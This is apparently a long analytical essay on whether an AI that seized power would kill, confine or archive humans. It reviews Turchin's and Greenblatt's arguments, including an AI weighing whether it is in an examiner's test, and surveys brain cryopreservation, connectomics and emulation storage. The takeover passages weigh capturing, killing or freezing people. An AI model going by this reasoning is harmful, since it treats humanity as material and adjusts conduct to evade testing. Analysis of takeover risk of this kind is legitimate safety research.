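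Freezing everyone would be a risky response to such a test because the AI cannot ask the examiner what it must do to pass. Turchin asks the AI to use at least a millionth of its resources to imitate a benevolent AI, which would not freeze people against their will. A simulation might also end soon after the takeover, before the AI had revived anyone. Some examiners might give the AI credit for not killing people outright, but keeping them alive would be safer.

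Turchin also thinks examiners would mostly simulate young AIs, because they are simpler to simulate and the results are more useful. If so, an AI should most strongly suspect a test while its position is insecure, which is when archiving would otherwise look most attractive.

It is doubtful how much weight an AI would give any of this. Turchin acknowledges that it might ignore unlikely scenarios with enormous stakes. He also discusses the objection that such scenarios cancel out, since one can invent others in which the AI should kill people. He replies that sparing people carries less risk. He estimates about a 1% chance that his message, or a better one, would make an unsafe AI safer.

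### Greenblatt's probabilities

Greenblatt guessed in his post that there was about an 85% chance that an AI which had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He gave about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, for instance because the AI was impatient, was racing other AIs, or never got around to acting on it. That left roughly a 70% chance that a small motive would exist and be enough. Separately, he gave perhaps a 30% chance of a large motive, one for which the AI would devote more than a thousandth of its resources.

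In the comments he gave separate estimates for caring and for trade, both using a threshold of one ten-billionth of the AI's resources:

- He put the chance that AIs care enough about people for their own sake to spend more than this on keeping them alive at about 35%.
- He put the chance that trade, causal or acausal, would make it worth spending more than this at about 75%, if the AIs care about acausal trade and nobody is paying even more for some other outcome.

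The commenter asked him how much of his optimism came from each source, and he guessed 60% from trade and 40% from intrinsic care. These numbers are loose, since in the same comments he also put the chance of a slightly kind AI at roughly 50%, and in an edit he said kindness and trade were both more than 50% likely. The commenter thought kindness should get no more than about 25% and personally put it much lower.

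The 75% assumes that AIs would care about acausal trade and that nobody would outbid the friends of humanity. These conditions are much of what the sceptics dispute, and Greenblatt gives no probability for either. If each had a 70% chance of holding, independently of the other, trade would provide the motive in only about 37% of cases. The estimates for caring about humans and for trade are also linked. The commenter suggested that both depend on how naturally kindness arises in minds, and Greenblatt agreed. He would lower both if he learned that humans, after reflection, would not care about rescuing other humans.

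Both estimates are about keeping people alive, and Greenblatt counts people as dead if their uploads never run. An AI whose motive was too weak to meet his threshold might still keep a record, so motives for archiving people are probably more common than motives for keeping them alive.

| Reason | Does a record the AI never revives satisfy it? | Does a record the AI revives later satisfy it? | Does a living person satisfy it? | What it favours |
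|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for what people want | No | Partly, if the person would otherwise have died | Yes | Living person |
| Liking humans | Only as a template | Yes | Yes | Neither, if new humans or imitations would do |
| Curiosity | Partly | Yes | Partly, because people age and change | Record |
| Keeping options open | Yes, if the record is good enough | Yes | Yes, but at a security cost | Record while the AI is insecure, living person afterwards |
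| Payment from aliens | Yes, since the buyer can do the reviving | Yes, for most buyers | Yes, for altruists | Record, unless buyers refuse to reward freezing |
| Acausal trade | Only for partners who want the information | Probably | Yes | Living person |
| Suspicion of a test | Probably not | Only if the test lasts long enough | Yes | Living person |

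## Freezing people: what preservation keeps and what it destroys

An AI that froze people for study, sale or later revival would gain little if freezing ruined their brains. The value of archiving, to the AI and to the people it freezes, depends on how much survives the process.

Researchers have two main ways to preserve a brain. Vitrification cools tissue into a glass-like solid without ice, in the hope that it will work again when warmed. Slices of mouse brain and whole pig kidneys have worked again after being stored this way. Aldehyde fixation uses chemicals such as formaldehyde to lock the brain's fine structure in place, so the brain can't simply be warmed and restarted. This method has kept the wiring in samples of pig brain clear enough to trace. Nobody has revived a whole mammal preserved by either method.

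### Cooling a brain without ice

Cold preserves tissue by slowing its chemistry. At −196 °C, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, most reactions nearly stop, so biological structures can stay stable for long periods, according to *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, which reviews the science behind human cryopreservation. But cooling tissue to that temperature by ordinary freezing forms ice crystals that break it up. *Cryopreservation of rat hippocampal slices by vitrification* compared freezing with vitrification in slices of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in forming memories. The frozen and thawed slices were severely damaged, while the vitrified slices mostly kept good or excellent structure.

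Vitrification replaces much of the water in the tissue with cryoprotectants, which work like antifreeze. It has four steps, and each can do harm:

1. A pump washes out the blood and sends cryoprotectant through the vessels, usually in rising concentrations. The chemicals are toxic, and they draw water out of the cells, which shrink.
2. The tissue cools. Cold injures some cells before they solidify, and ice forms if the tissue holds too little cryoprotectant or cools too slowly.
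3. At around −120 °C, the liquid sets as a glass, a change known as the glass transition. The tissue then cools further, to somewhere between −130 °C and −196 °C, for storage. If some parts cool faster than others, the strain can crack the glass.
4. To use the tissue again, someone warms it and washes out the cryoprotectant. Slow warming gives ice a second chance to form, uneven warming can cause more cracks, and water rushing back into the cells makes them swell.

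German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026), in *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, tried to limit all these injuries at once in thin slices of mouse brain. They needed a solution of at least 58% to prevent all ice during cooling. At 65%, no ice formed even with slow warming, but the tissue used less than half as much oxygen as fresh tissue, a sign of poisoning. They chose 59%, which cut oxygen use by about a fifth and reliably prevented ice only with rapid warming, at about 80 °C a second. Cooling the slices to a glass did not measurably lower their oxygen use further, so the chemicals, rather than the cold, seem to have caused the loss.

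A slice a third of a millimetre thick can warm that fast, but heat takes much longer to reach the middle of a human brain. Anyone warming a brain from the outside would have to accept either some ice or a more toxic dose. An AI could freeze people before solving this problem, but to revive them it would have to solve it or find another way to use the tissue.

### What has worked again after warming

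German's team, based mainly at the University of Erlangen, stored its slices for ten minutes to seven days. After warming, the cells' mitochondria were slightly swollen but recovered within hours, and the tissue then looked the same as untreated tissue under an electron microscope. Nerve cells fired and passed signals to one another.

Synapses, the connections between cells, could also still undergo long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in strength after intense stimulation. Many neuroscientists regard it as a basis of learning. In one hippocampal pathway, this strengthening measured about 158% in untreated slices and 138% in vitrified ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but each group had only seven or eight slices. The recovery was incomplete because one type of cell fired less readily than before and some short-term changes in signalling were weaker.

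Slices of this kind deteriorate within 10 to 15 hours even if they were never frozen, so the team could not look for slower damage. The experiment showed that the machinery for storing new memories could restart, which is encouraging, but it did not test whether anything the mice had already learned survived.

The same team then tried whole mouse brains, still inside the skull, and had much more trouble. The blood–brain barrier, which lines the brain's blood vessels, lets water out much faster than it lets cryoprotectant in. When the team raised the concentration gradually, as it had with the slices, the brains shrank to about 45% of their normal weight and never responded again. Alternating full-strength solution with a weaker fluid that restored some of the water kept them at about 70%. The team stored these brains at −140 °C for up to eight days, warmed them, and cut slices from the hippocampus.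 Only one attempt in three yielded usable tissue, in which synapses worked and could still strengthen. The team acknowledged that it may have been reporting best cases, because it left out brains that showed no electrical activity.

No mouse woke up in this experiment, and the procedure included removing part of the skull. A human brain is about 3,000 times heavier than a mouse brain, and the team warned that its cooling and warming methods were already close to their size limit. German described the study in BBC Science Focus' *We're closer than ever to bringing back life from cryogenic freezing* as "a proof of principle in neural cryobiology, not a demonstration of whole-organism cryostasis."

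Cryopreservation has advanced further with other organs. According to Scientific American's *Can Our Minds Live Forever?*, Greg Fahy, a cryobiologist at the California company 21st Century Medicine, reported in 2009 that his team had cooled a rabbit kidney to −135 °C, warmed it and transplanted it. In 2023, a group at the University of Minnesota transplanted vitrified rat kidneys, which Nautilus calls the first vitrified organs to sustain normal function after a transplant.

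In 2026, a team including a Minnesota surgeon did the same with pig kidneys, which are about the size of human ones. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says the team filled the kidneys with cryoprotectant and tiny iron oxide particles before cooling them to −150 °C. After months of storage, and in one case more than a year, an electromagnetic field heated the particles, which warmed each kidney evenly from within. The transplanted kidneys regained their colour and made urine. The team has not yet shown that the kidneys can keep an animal alive for long, and the work has not been peer reviewed.

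This technique addresses the problem of warming something large, and an AI might extend it to brains. But it does nothing about the blood–brain barrier, which kidneys lack. A kidney can also be useful with some of its cells missing, and those cells hold no information that a transplant patient needs. A brain that worked again but had lost the connections that hold its memories would be a failure for anyone who hoped to recover the person.

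### A human brain after years in storage

An AI might not need the tissue to work again if the structure that holds someone's memories and character survived well enough to repair or scan. Most people stored by cryonics organisations were counting on something like this, but until recently there was little evidence about the state of their brains.

Fahy's team described vitrifying rabbit brains in a 2026 preprint, *Ultrastructural and Histological Cryopreservation of Mammalian Brains by Vitrification*. The team pumped a vitrification solution called M22 through the brains, vitrified and warmed them, and found no visible ice damage. But the brains had shrunk so much that their fine structure was hard to make out. When the team partly washed out the M22, the brains expanded and recognisable structure reappeared. Diluting the solution further damaged the tissue, probably because the remaining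 cryoprotectant drew water into the cells too quickly. The team thinks it can prevent this.

The preprint also covers samples from the brain of Stephen Coles, who died of cancer at 73. The conditions were poor, as they would be for many people. His brain was short of oxygen for two days before he died, and about three hours passed after his death before the solution entered his blood vessels. The samples then spent four years in liquid nitrogen, and no ice formed during cooling or warming. The cells and synapses looked dark and shrivelled but mostly intact, and partial rehydration restored the normal shape of one common type of brain cell.

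That is better than sceptics of cryonics might have expected, but it falls far short of showing that his brain's wiring survived. Fahy's team examined the rehydrated human samples only with a light microscope, which cannot show whether someone could follow each nerve fibre to its synapses. Shrinkage can also hide broken membranes by pressing everything together. The samples were small and came from one brain, so they may not represent the rest of it.

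### Fixing the brain's structure with aldehydes

Aurelia Song developed aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation while working at 21st Century Medicine, and now works at the preservation company Nectome. In *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, she explains that neuroscientists could fix a brain almost instantly but had no way to keep it intact for a century, while cryonicists could store a brain indefinitely but damaged it when filling it with cryoprotectant.

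Song combined chemical fixation with vitrification. A pump washes out the blood and replaces it with aldehydes, which chemically link proteins and hold them in place. The fixed brain can then absorb cryoprotectant slowly, without being crushed by sudden water loss, and be cooled until it becomes a glass.

The chemical links that hold the structure together also prevent revival by warming. A living cell depends on proteins that move and change shape, and fixation stops them. *Biostasis*, a research roadmap for preserving and reviving people, describes fixation as preserving form extremely well but altering the tissue's molecular state. Nectome's founders once described their procedure as "100% fatal", according to Fortune (2018). To bring someone back from a fixed brain, an AI would have to undo billions of these links without disturbing the structure they hold in place, or read the structure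 and rebuild the person some other way.

Fixation produces a record whose quality others can check. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* explains that the foundation's prize for preserving a large mammal's brain mainly required the connectome, the pattern of connections between neurons, to survive. Ken Hayworth, the neuroscientist who started the foundation, spent three days watching Song preserve, vitrify and rewarm a rabbit brain and a pig brain. He sealed the samples with tamper-proof stickers whenever he was not watching them, then cut and imaged them himself. The images resolved details of 8 to 16 nanometres, much smaller than a synapse, which is typically about 100 nanometres wide. Hayworth and another neuroscientist, Sebastian Seung, traced neurons through the images and awarded Song the prize.

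This is the strongest evidence that a whole large brain can keep its wiring in storage. But the judges examined only a tiny part of each brain, because nobody could image a whole one. They chose samples at random from different regions, so they probably didn't miss widespread damage, though they could have missed a small ruined patch.

In a later test, Andrew Critch, co-founder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, watched Song preserve a rat. She waited five minutes after its heart stopped, to imitate the delay that surgery would cause in a person. She stored half the brain at −32 °C overnight and kept the other half in an oven at 60 °C, which she estimates is equivalent to at least a week at room temperature. Critch picked slices at random and had a university laboratory image them. After consulting several neuroscientists, he judged that both halves were traceable and almost equally well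 preserved, and he recommended investing $550,000 in Nectome. Song describes both tests in a post promoting her company's service, but other people selected and imaged the samples.

Fixation would appeal to an AI that had just taken power because a fixed brain tolerates cooling mistakes that would destroy a vitrified one. The AI could also check its work with an electron microscope, without reviving anyone. But fixation rules out reviving the original tissue just by warming it and supplying clean blood. Even if that loss is small because such a revival would never have worked, it is serious for people who think they would survive only if their own brain started again.

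### The minutes after the heart stops

An AI that killed people before preserving them would avoid the danger of capturing them alive, but it would have to preserve each brain before too much of it decayed.

Song's original method began while the animal was alive and unconscious, so the pumps took over directly from the heart. The law forbids this in people. Even patients who choose an assisted death must be declared legally dead before preservation can begin. Song spent years adapting the method to that limit. Her team's 2026 preprint, *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain*, showed that pig brains remained traceable if the team started washing out the blood within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest. Song's post gives a limit of 12 minutes, based on experiments with rats.

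After this point, the preserving fluid no longer reaches all the tissue. Song shows two brains, one preserved well and the other poorly because of a delay of a few minutes. Her fastest surgery on the pigs took four and a half minutes, which left some room for error, but she had also injected the rat that Critch watched with a blood thinner before it died. Future Timeline's *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026) notes that the pig study did not restore brain activity and was never meant to.

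Human brains have been preserved less well than pig brains. Song preserved the body of a 46-year-old man about 90 minutes after death and thinks the man's brain may be the best-preserved whole human brain in the world. Hayworth looked at the images and did not think the wiring could be traced, and some regions had received no fluid. A case report, *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying*, describes a brain that pathologists removed 20 hours after death and soaked in fixative. Synapses were still visible under an electron microscope, but small holes had opened throughout the surrounding tissue.

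A brain whose connections no one can trace today may still hold information. The decay is gradual, and the blood vessels seem to fail before the cells do. In one experiment, researchers pumped a blood substitute through pig brains four hours after death and restored metabolism and some synaptic activity, but no brain-wide activity. A far more capable AI might reconstruct connections that look too blurred for a neuroscientist to trace. Nobody knows how much it could recover, and Song's rule is to assume that a brain is untraceable until someone shows otherwise.

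On present evidence, killing people first and preserving them afterwards would work only if a machine reached each body within about 15 minutes. With current methods, most of the scans that robots make of the newly dead in *AI 2027* would show badly damaged tissue, unless the robots were already beside the victims when they died. The AI would lose people who died in fires, under rubble or in places it did not control.

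An AI has no reason to respect laws about assisted dying, so it could anaesthetise a captive and start the pumps while the heart was still beating, as Song did with her first rabbits and pigs. Nectome proposed something close to this for terminally ill volunteers in 2018. An AI that wanted good records would have to take people alive, when they are most able to resist. If it put its own safety first, it would have to accept poorer records or none.

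### What neuroscientists expect a preserved brain to contain

There is some reason to think that preservation does not destroy what memories depend on. If it did, tracing every connection in a brain would be pointless. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients' long-term memories survive, so those memories cannot depend on continuous activity. Fixation and cooling stop all activity and erase the differences in electrical charge across cell membranes, but probably leave most of the molecules in place.

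In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory and 279 had presented work at a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. About 230 finished the survey.

The main question was how likely it was that a brain successfully preserved by Song's aldehyde method would keep enough information "to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories". The median answer was 41%. Answers clustered around 75% and 10%, so few people seem to have held a view near the median. The median was 30% among the memory specialists and 50% among the others, but there were so few specialists that the difference could be chance.

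A second, more demanding question was whether someone could in theory use a preserved brain to build an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour, given a detailed map of that brain and general data about how the species' brain cells behave. The median answer was 40%, almost the same as for decoding a few memories. It rose to 62% if researchers had also recorded the activity of that animal's brain cells beforehand.

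About 70% of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strength of those connections, rather than finer molecular details. Only 46% agreed that a complete static snapshot of a brain, including its molecules, would be enough to read out even one specific memory, and 32% disagreed. When the survey asked what else would be needed, the most common answer was a record of changing brain activity.

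These figures are opinions about something no one has tested. Only 7% of the conference group and 12% of the specialists replied, but the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so people with strong views on brain preservation had no special reason to take part. Respondents were asked to assume that preservation had gone perfectly, so their answers do not apply to a brain that an AI reached an hour after death, or to one that shrank to half its weight during vitrification. The survey did not cover whether the decoded memories would amount to the same person.

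The median respondent expected the first human brain emulation around 2125, and only about one in ten gave less than a 10% chance that one would ever exist. The survey did not cover a world in which superhuman AI does the research, so that date is little help in estimating how long an AI would need. The gap between 40% and 62% may matter more to an AI choosing how to archive people. With the right instruments, it could study a living captive's brain activity before preserving the brain, but it could not do this with someone it had already killed.

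## Scanning people: what a stored copy would need to contain

An AI that stored people as data instead of frozen tissue would have to decide what to record. If a scan left out something essential, the AI could be unable to revive the person from it, even if the scan were extremely detailed.

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) set out the problem in the form researchers still use. The roadmap grew out of a 2007 workshop that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held with experts in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished a simulation, which only matches a brain's outward behaviour, from an emulation, which produces that behaviour through the same internal steps as the brain.

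*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) compares a brain emulation with a language model that has learned from someone's diary. The model could copy the diarist's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make up an answer, while an emulation would either find the memory or report that it was missing.

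Like Hanson before them, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that people could emulate a brain without understanding how it works as a whole. The rules for how its small parts change from moment to moment are probably much the same in every human brain, so an AI could work them out once and reuse them. The record of the parts differs from person to person, so it has to come from each person's own brain.

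### How much detail is enough

The roadmap ranks possible emulations by detail in eleven levels. The coarsest treat large parts of the brain as units with a known function, and the finest simulate single molecules and their quantum behaviour. Most workshop participants expected an emulation to need a level in the middle. Level 4 is a network of firing neurons, level 5 adds the electrical state of their membranes, and level 6 adds the concentrations of chemicals inside them. Level 7 adds proteins.

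In practice, an AI would be choosing between three kinds of scan:

- **Connections only.** This is a map of which neurons connect to which. It falls short of level 4 because it leaves out how strong each connection is and whether it makes the next cell more or less likely to fire.
- **Connections with strengths and cell types.** This is roughly level 4. It could reach level 5 if knowing a cell's type were enough to predict its electrical behaviour.
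- **Molecular state.** This corresponds to levels 6 and 7, and records which molecules are where and in what condition.

Storing only a map of the connections between neurons would probably lose a great deal. Most neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston's team thought that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and their strength. Learning might therefore change the strengths while leaving the map almost the same.

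Researchers who model animal brains already estimate the strength of connections from images, usually by counting the synapses between two cells and treating a higher count as a stronger link. They also infer which signalling chemical each cell releases, which indicates whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours. These estimates are crude. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that electron microscopes capture very little about signalling chemicals, receptors or ion channels, all of which affect how strong a synapse is and how readily a cell fires.

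Part of the 2008 roadmap is out of date. Sandberg and Bostrom expected computers to be powerful enough for a level 4 emulation by about 2019 if they kept improving at their usual rate. That was a reasonable forecast for raw processing. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers have since run simulations approaching the size of a human brain on large clusters of graphics chips, using very simplified cells. Memory and the speed of communication between chips now limit such simulations more than processing does. Data from real brains is in even shorter supply, and without it a simulation of human size doesn't model any actual person.

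Nobody has settled which level of detail is enough. Zanichelli and colleagues list glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones, direct electrical links between neurons and the diffusion of signalling molecules among the things that might matter. They propose collecting every kind of data from worms, flies and young zebrafish, then testing which details an emulation can do without. An AI that scanned people before anyone had done this work would have to guess which details to record.

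### Why scanning destroys the brain

Every current method of tracing a whole brain's wiring starts with dead tissue. Technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and follows each nerve fibre from one slice to the next, and people correct its mistakes.

A team that mapped a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord used a variation on this method. It cut the tissue into 66 pieces, then repeatedly scanned the surface of each piece and shaved off a layer about a ten-thousandth of the width of a human hair. Seven microscopes ran for a year, according to *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, an announcement from UKRI, Britain's public research funder.

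Newer methods may be faster and capture more, but they also need dead tissue. In expansion microscopy, researchers swell the tissue until its synapses are visible under a light microscope. They can also label proteins and give neurons molecular barcodes so that software can match fragments of the same neuron. X-ray microscopes can work with much thicker slices, but they have resolved individual synapses only under specialised laboratory conditions.

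Attempts to map synapses in living animals are at an early stage. Convergent Research, a non-profit that sets up research organisations, announced in 2026 that a new British one called Meridial would receive an initial £14 million to build a microscope for this purpose. Meridial wants to follow how connections change over time in particular circuits, a much smaller task than scanning an entire human brain through the skull.

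With present methods, an AI could scan each person only once. If it later needed data on a protein it hadn't recorded, it could not go back to the brain and measure it.

### What researchers have mapped

The first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain appeared in 2024. It covers about 130,000 neurons, according to NEPM's *UVM receives $19M grant to create a national neuroscience hub* (2026). The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for the diagram.

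The male fly map followed in the journal *Cell* in September 2026, and includes the nerve cord as well as the brain. The whole nervous system is about the size of a poppy seed. UKRI puts the map at 166,700 neurons and 124 million connections. The New Indian Express article *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* reports that the work took about four years. Its figure of 300 million connections is higher than UKRI's probably because the two sources count differently, since a single synapse in a fly usually contacts several cells.

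The largest detailed map of mouse brain tissue covers about a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. MICrONS Consortium (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, recorded the activity of around 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then reconstructed the same tissue from electron microscope images. The map contains more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses, but people have proofread only a subset of the neurons. The work took more than 150 researchers seven years and used 25,000 slices of tissue, according to the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero*.

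This is less than 1% of a mouse brain. Bock, who was not involved, told The New York Times (2025) that mapping the whole brain was "totally doable". Zanichelli and colleagues describe efforts to reach 10 cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of the brain. NEPM reports that Bock is also leading a five-year, $19 million imaging observatory. Its subjects include mouse neurons, shark eyes and microscopic parasites, but its announced aim is to share the technology widely rather than to map a whole mouse brain.

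The largest piece of human brain mapped at nanoscale resolution is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole brain. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Berger and colleagues, 2024) describes this tissue, which surgeons had removed to reach the source of a patient's epilepsy. It contains about 57,000 cells, including around 16,000 neurons, of which people had fully proofread only 104 by the time of Zanichelli's report.

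Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the original project on the roundworm *C. elegans*, which finished in 1986, to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. That is probably too low, because many human neurons are far larger than a young fish's and have much longer fibres.

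The imaging would also be very slow at today's speeds. The male fly's nervous system has a volume of about 0.054 cubic millimetres, so each of the seven microscopes covered less than 0.01 cubic millimetres in a year. One such microscope would need around 160 million years to image a human brain. Faster microscopes already exist, and the estimate of months in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* depends on better methods and many machines working at once.

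### From a map to a working brain

A complete map of a brain is not enough to work out how to make it run correctly. The roundworm has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had its wiring diagram for 40 years. Models based on it now reproduce some of the worm's behaviours, but Zanichelli and colleagues still describe inferring function from structure as an unsolved problem.

The best-known recent attempt is a virtual fruit fly from the company Eon Systems. In March 2026, a co-founder shared a video of the fly walking towards food, stopping to clean itself and then eating. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim, which many people online took to mean that Eon had uploaded a fly.

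Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is more modest. The team combined existing models of the fly's brain and body, and the loop between them repeats every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world, such as dust on the antennae or sugar on the legs, activate the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model, which uses the 2024 wiring diagram, calculates how other neurons respond.
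3. The program reads a small number of output neurons and turns their activity into simple commands, such as "turn" or "groom".
4. Controllers that had already learned to imitate real flies move the body, which changes what the fly senses.

Eon says its simulated neurons are highly simplified, and that learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing. The team chose many of the links between brain and body by hand. The simulated visual activity in the demonstration had little influence on what the fly did.

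The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the body model does the walking and grooming, while the brain model only switches these routines on. With a body like that, even a random signal could produce behaviour that looks like a fly's. The foundation thinks researchers should compare the model's internal activity with a living fly's and check whether an upload carries one individual's memories or synaptic weights.

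Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, tested how misleading realistic behaviour can be. They connected a model of the roundworm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly's body. They fed signals from the fly's legs into the worm's sensory neurons at random, then trained a separate artificial network to turn the worm's output into leg movements. The result walked much like a real fly, although worms have no legs and a fly uses more neurons to control its legs than a worm has in its whole body. The worm's wiring stayed fixed during training, so only the artificial network learned. The researchers say a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm model.

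The reviewers considered the evidence for the basic claim solid but asked for more analysis. The experiment shows that realistic performance is weak evidence that an emulation is correct. It did not directly test Eon's model, which uses a fly's brain with a fly's body and links many of the neurons according to their known roles.

An AI with a store of human scans could fit a flawed emulation with a trained interface that made it talk fluently, and the result might sound like the person while lacking their memories. To check the emulation's accuracy, the AI would need recordings of that person's brain activity from before the scan. Researchers can record about a million neurons at once in a mouse, roughly 1% of its brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to make whole-brain recording in mammals extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

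Individual differences are hard to check even in flies. Genetically identical flies have lasting habits of their own, such as a tendency to turn left. An emulation of one particular fly should have the same habits as that fly, but Eon does not claim that its model does.

### How much storage everyone would need

The data from the human fragment is a starting point for estimating how much storage a population would need. It takes up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 × 10^15 bytes), according to Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain*. The mouse sample, which was almost the same size, took up 1.6 petabytes, so the figure seems typical of this kind of imaging.

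A brain of 1.2 litres has a volume of 1.2 million cubic millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues say that a cubic millimetre is 0.00007% of a human brain, which implies about 1.4 million. (A table in the same report gives 0.000001%. That would make the brain about 100 litres, so it must be a mistake.) Using the smaller volume:

1.4 × 10^15 bytes × 1.2 × 10^6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^21 bytes per person

This is 1.7 zettabytes per person, a little below the 2 to 2.8 zettabytes that Zanichelli and colleagues estimate. For 8.2 billion people, the total is about 1.4 × 10^31 bytes.

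Industry projections suggest that all the drives and tapes on Earth can hold roughly 20 zettabytes, or 2 × 10^22 bytes. That would be enough for the raw images of about 12 people. The best compression methods that Zanichelli and colleagues mention shrink the images by up to 128 times, which would make room for only about 1,500 people.

To store everyone, an AI would have to extract the useful information from the scans and discard the images. A common guess for the size of this record is 10^14 to 10^15 bytes per person, and a rough calculation suggests that the upper end is more realistic. Scientific American's *Biggest Brain Map Ever Shows Mouse Neurons in Stunning Detail* says the fragment of human brain has 150 million synapses. If the whole brain were equally dense, it would have about 1.8 × 10^14. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, or nearly five bytes. Adding two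 bytes for each synapse's strength and type brings the record to about 1.3 × 10^15 bytes. A record of 10^14 bytes would leave only about half a byte per synapse, so the AI would have to exploit regularities in the wiring.

A second calculation gives a similar answer. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simulated mouse neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons needed the same, storing a person would take 1.3 to 2.6 × 10^15 bytes. Neither calculation includes a full record of the brain's molecules, which could be far larger.

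| What the AI keeps | One person (bytes) | 8.2 billion people (bytes) | Multiple of the world's storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw images | 1.7 × 10^21 | 1.4 × 10^31 | About 700 million |
| Images after 128-fold compression | 1.3 × 10^19 | 1.1 × 10^29 | About 5 million |
| Compact record, high guess | 10^15 | 8.2 × 10^24 | About 400 |
| Compact record, low guess | 10^14 | 8.2 × 10^23 | About 40 |

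A record of 10^15 bytes would fill 33 hard drives of 30 terabytes each. Storing everyone this way would take about 270 billion drives, without spare copies. That is a huge amount of manufacturing for an AI that has just taken power, but it might be trivial for one with an industry many times larger than today's. With the storage that exists now, an AI could hold compact records of 20 million to 200 million people if it erased everything else.

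An AI might save space by storing only one copy of what all brains have in common. How much this would save depends on how much brains differ. Researchers know little about that even in flies, because they have only two complete maps of adult brains to compare.

The compact record also makes the AI's uncertainty about detail a bigger problem. Reducing the raw images to 10^15 bytes means discarding all but about a millionth of the data. Since the AI could not store the images in the meantime, its software would have to interpret them as they came off the microscope. The tissue would also be gone, so the AI could not recover anything the software had treated as noise.

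### What would have to be invented

Beyond preserving brains well enough to scan, an AI that wanted to store a whole population as data would need several things that do not exist:

1. Microscopes that work many thousands of times faster and also record the molecules that turn out to matter.
2. Software that can trace a human brain's wiring without people correcting it.
3. Rules for working out how a cell behaves from its structure, which someone has tested on living brains.
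4. A way to tell whether a scan is good enough, when the person is no longer there to compare it with.
5. Factories that can produce tens or hundreds of times the world's present storage.

People who expect an AI to scan humanity assume that a superintelligence could invent the necessary technology. This is most plausible for the microscopes and the software. Zanichelli and colleagues think mapping a mammal's brain is technically challenging but see no fundamental limit, partly because fixed tissue does not change during imaging. AI already does much of the tracing.

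It is harder to be confident about the rules and the checks. Finding out which details matter requires experiments on living brains, and thinking faster does not make a mouse learn or forget faster. A superintelligence might need far fewer experiments than people would, or might learn enough from existing data, but nobody has shown that those data are enough.

An AI could postpone most of these problems by preserving brains without scanning them. It would not have to choose a level of detail, build the storage or work out how to emulate a brain until it was secure. The tissue would take up about 1.2 litres per person, and whatever survived preservation could be scanned later.

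## Comparing archiving with killing and confinement

An AI that preserved brains and left the scanning for later would still have to find, capture and process billions of people. It could avoid this by killing them, or it could keep them alive in shelters. Archiving makes sense for the AI only if it works better than both alternatives.

### What sparing people would take

In his reply to Soares under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its resources by killing people. He estimated that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and thought most societies would spend far more than that on goals as minor as treating fictional characters well.

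An AI that didn't keep the Earth livable would mostly gain time. If it built factories and power plants as fast as it could, it would ruin the human habitat and kill many people as a by-product. Christiano guessed that building slowly enough to keep the Earth livable would delay the AI by something closer to a month than a year. Soares had suggested that the AI could also gain energy by burning living things. He recalled, without redoing the calculation, that a square metre of biosphere holds about ten times the energy it receives from sunlight in a day. On that figure, burning the biosphere would give the AI a one-time gain of about ten days of sunlight. Christiano called this a rounding error next to the delay.

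In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt similarly estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably slow the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, losing it well under a billionth of its eventual resources. Keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth of those resources, or even less.

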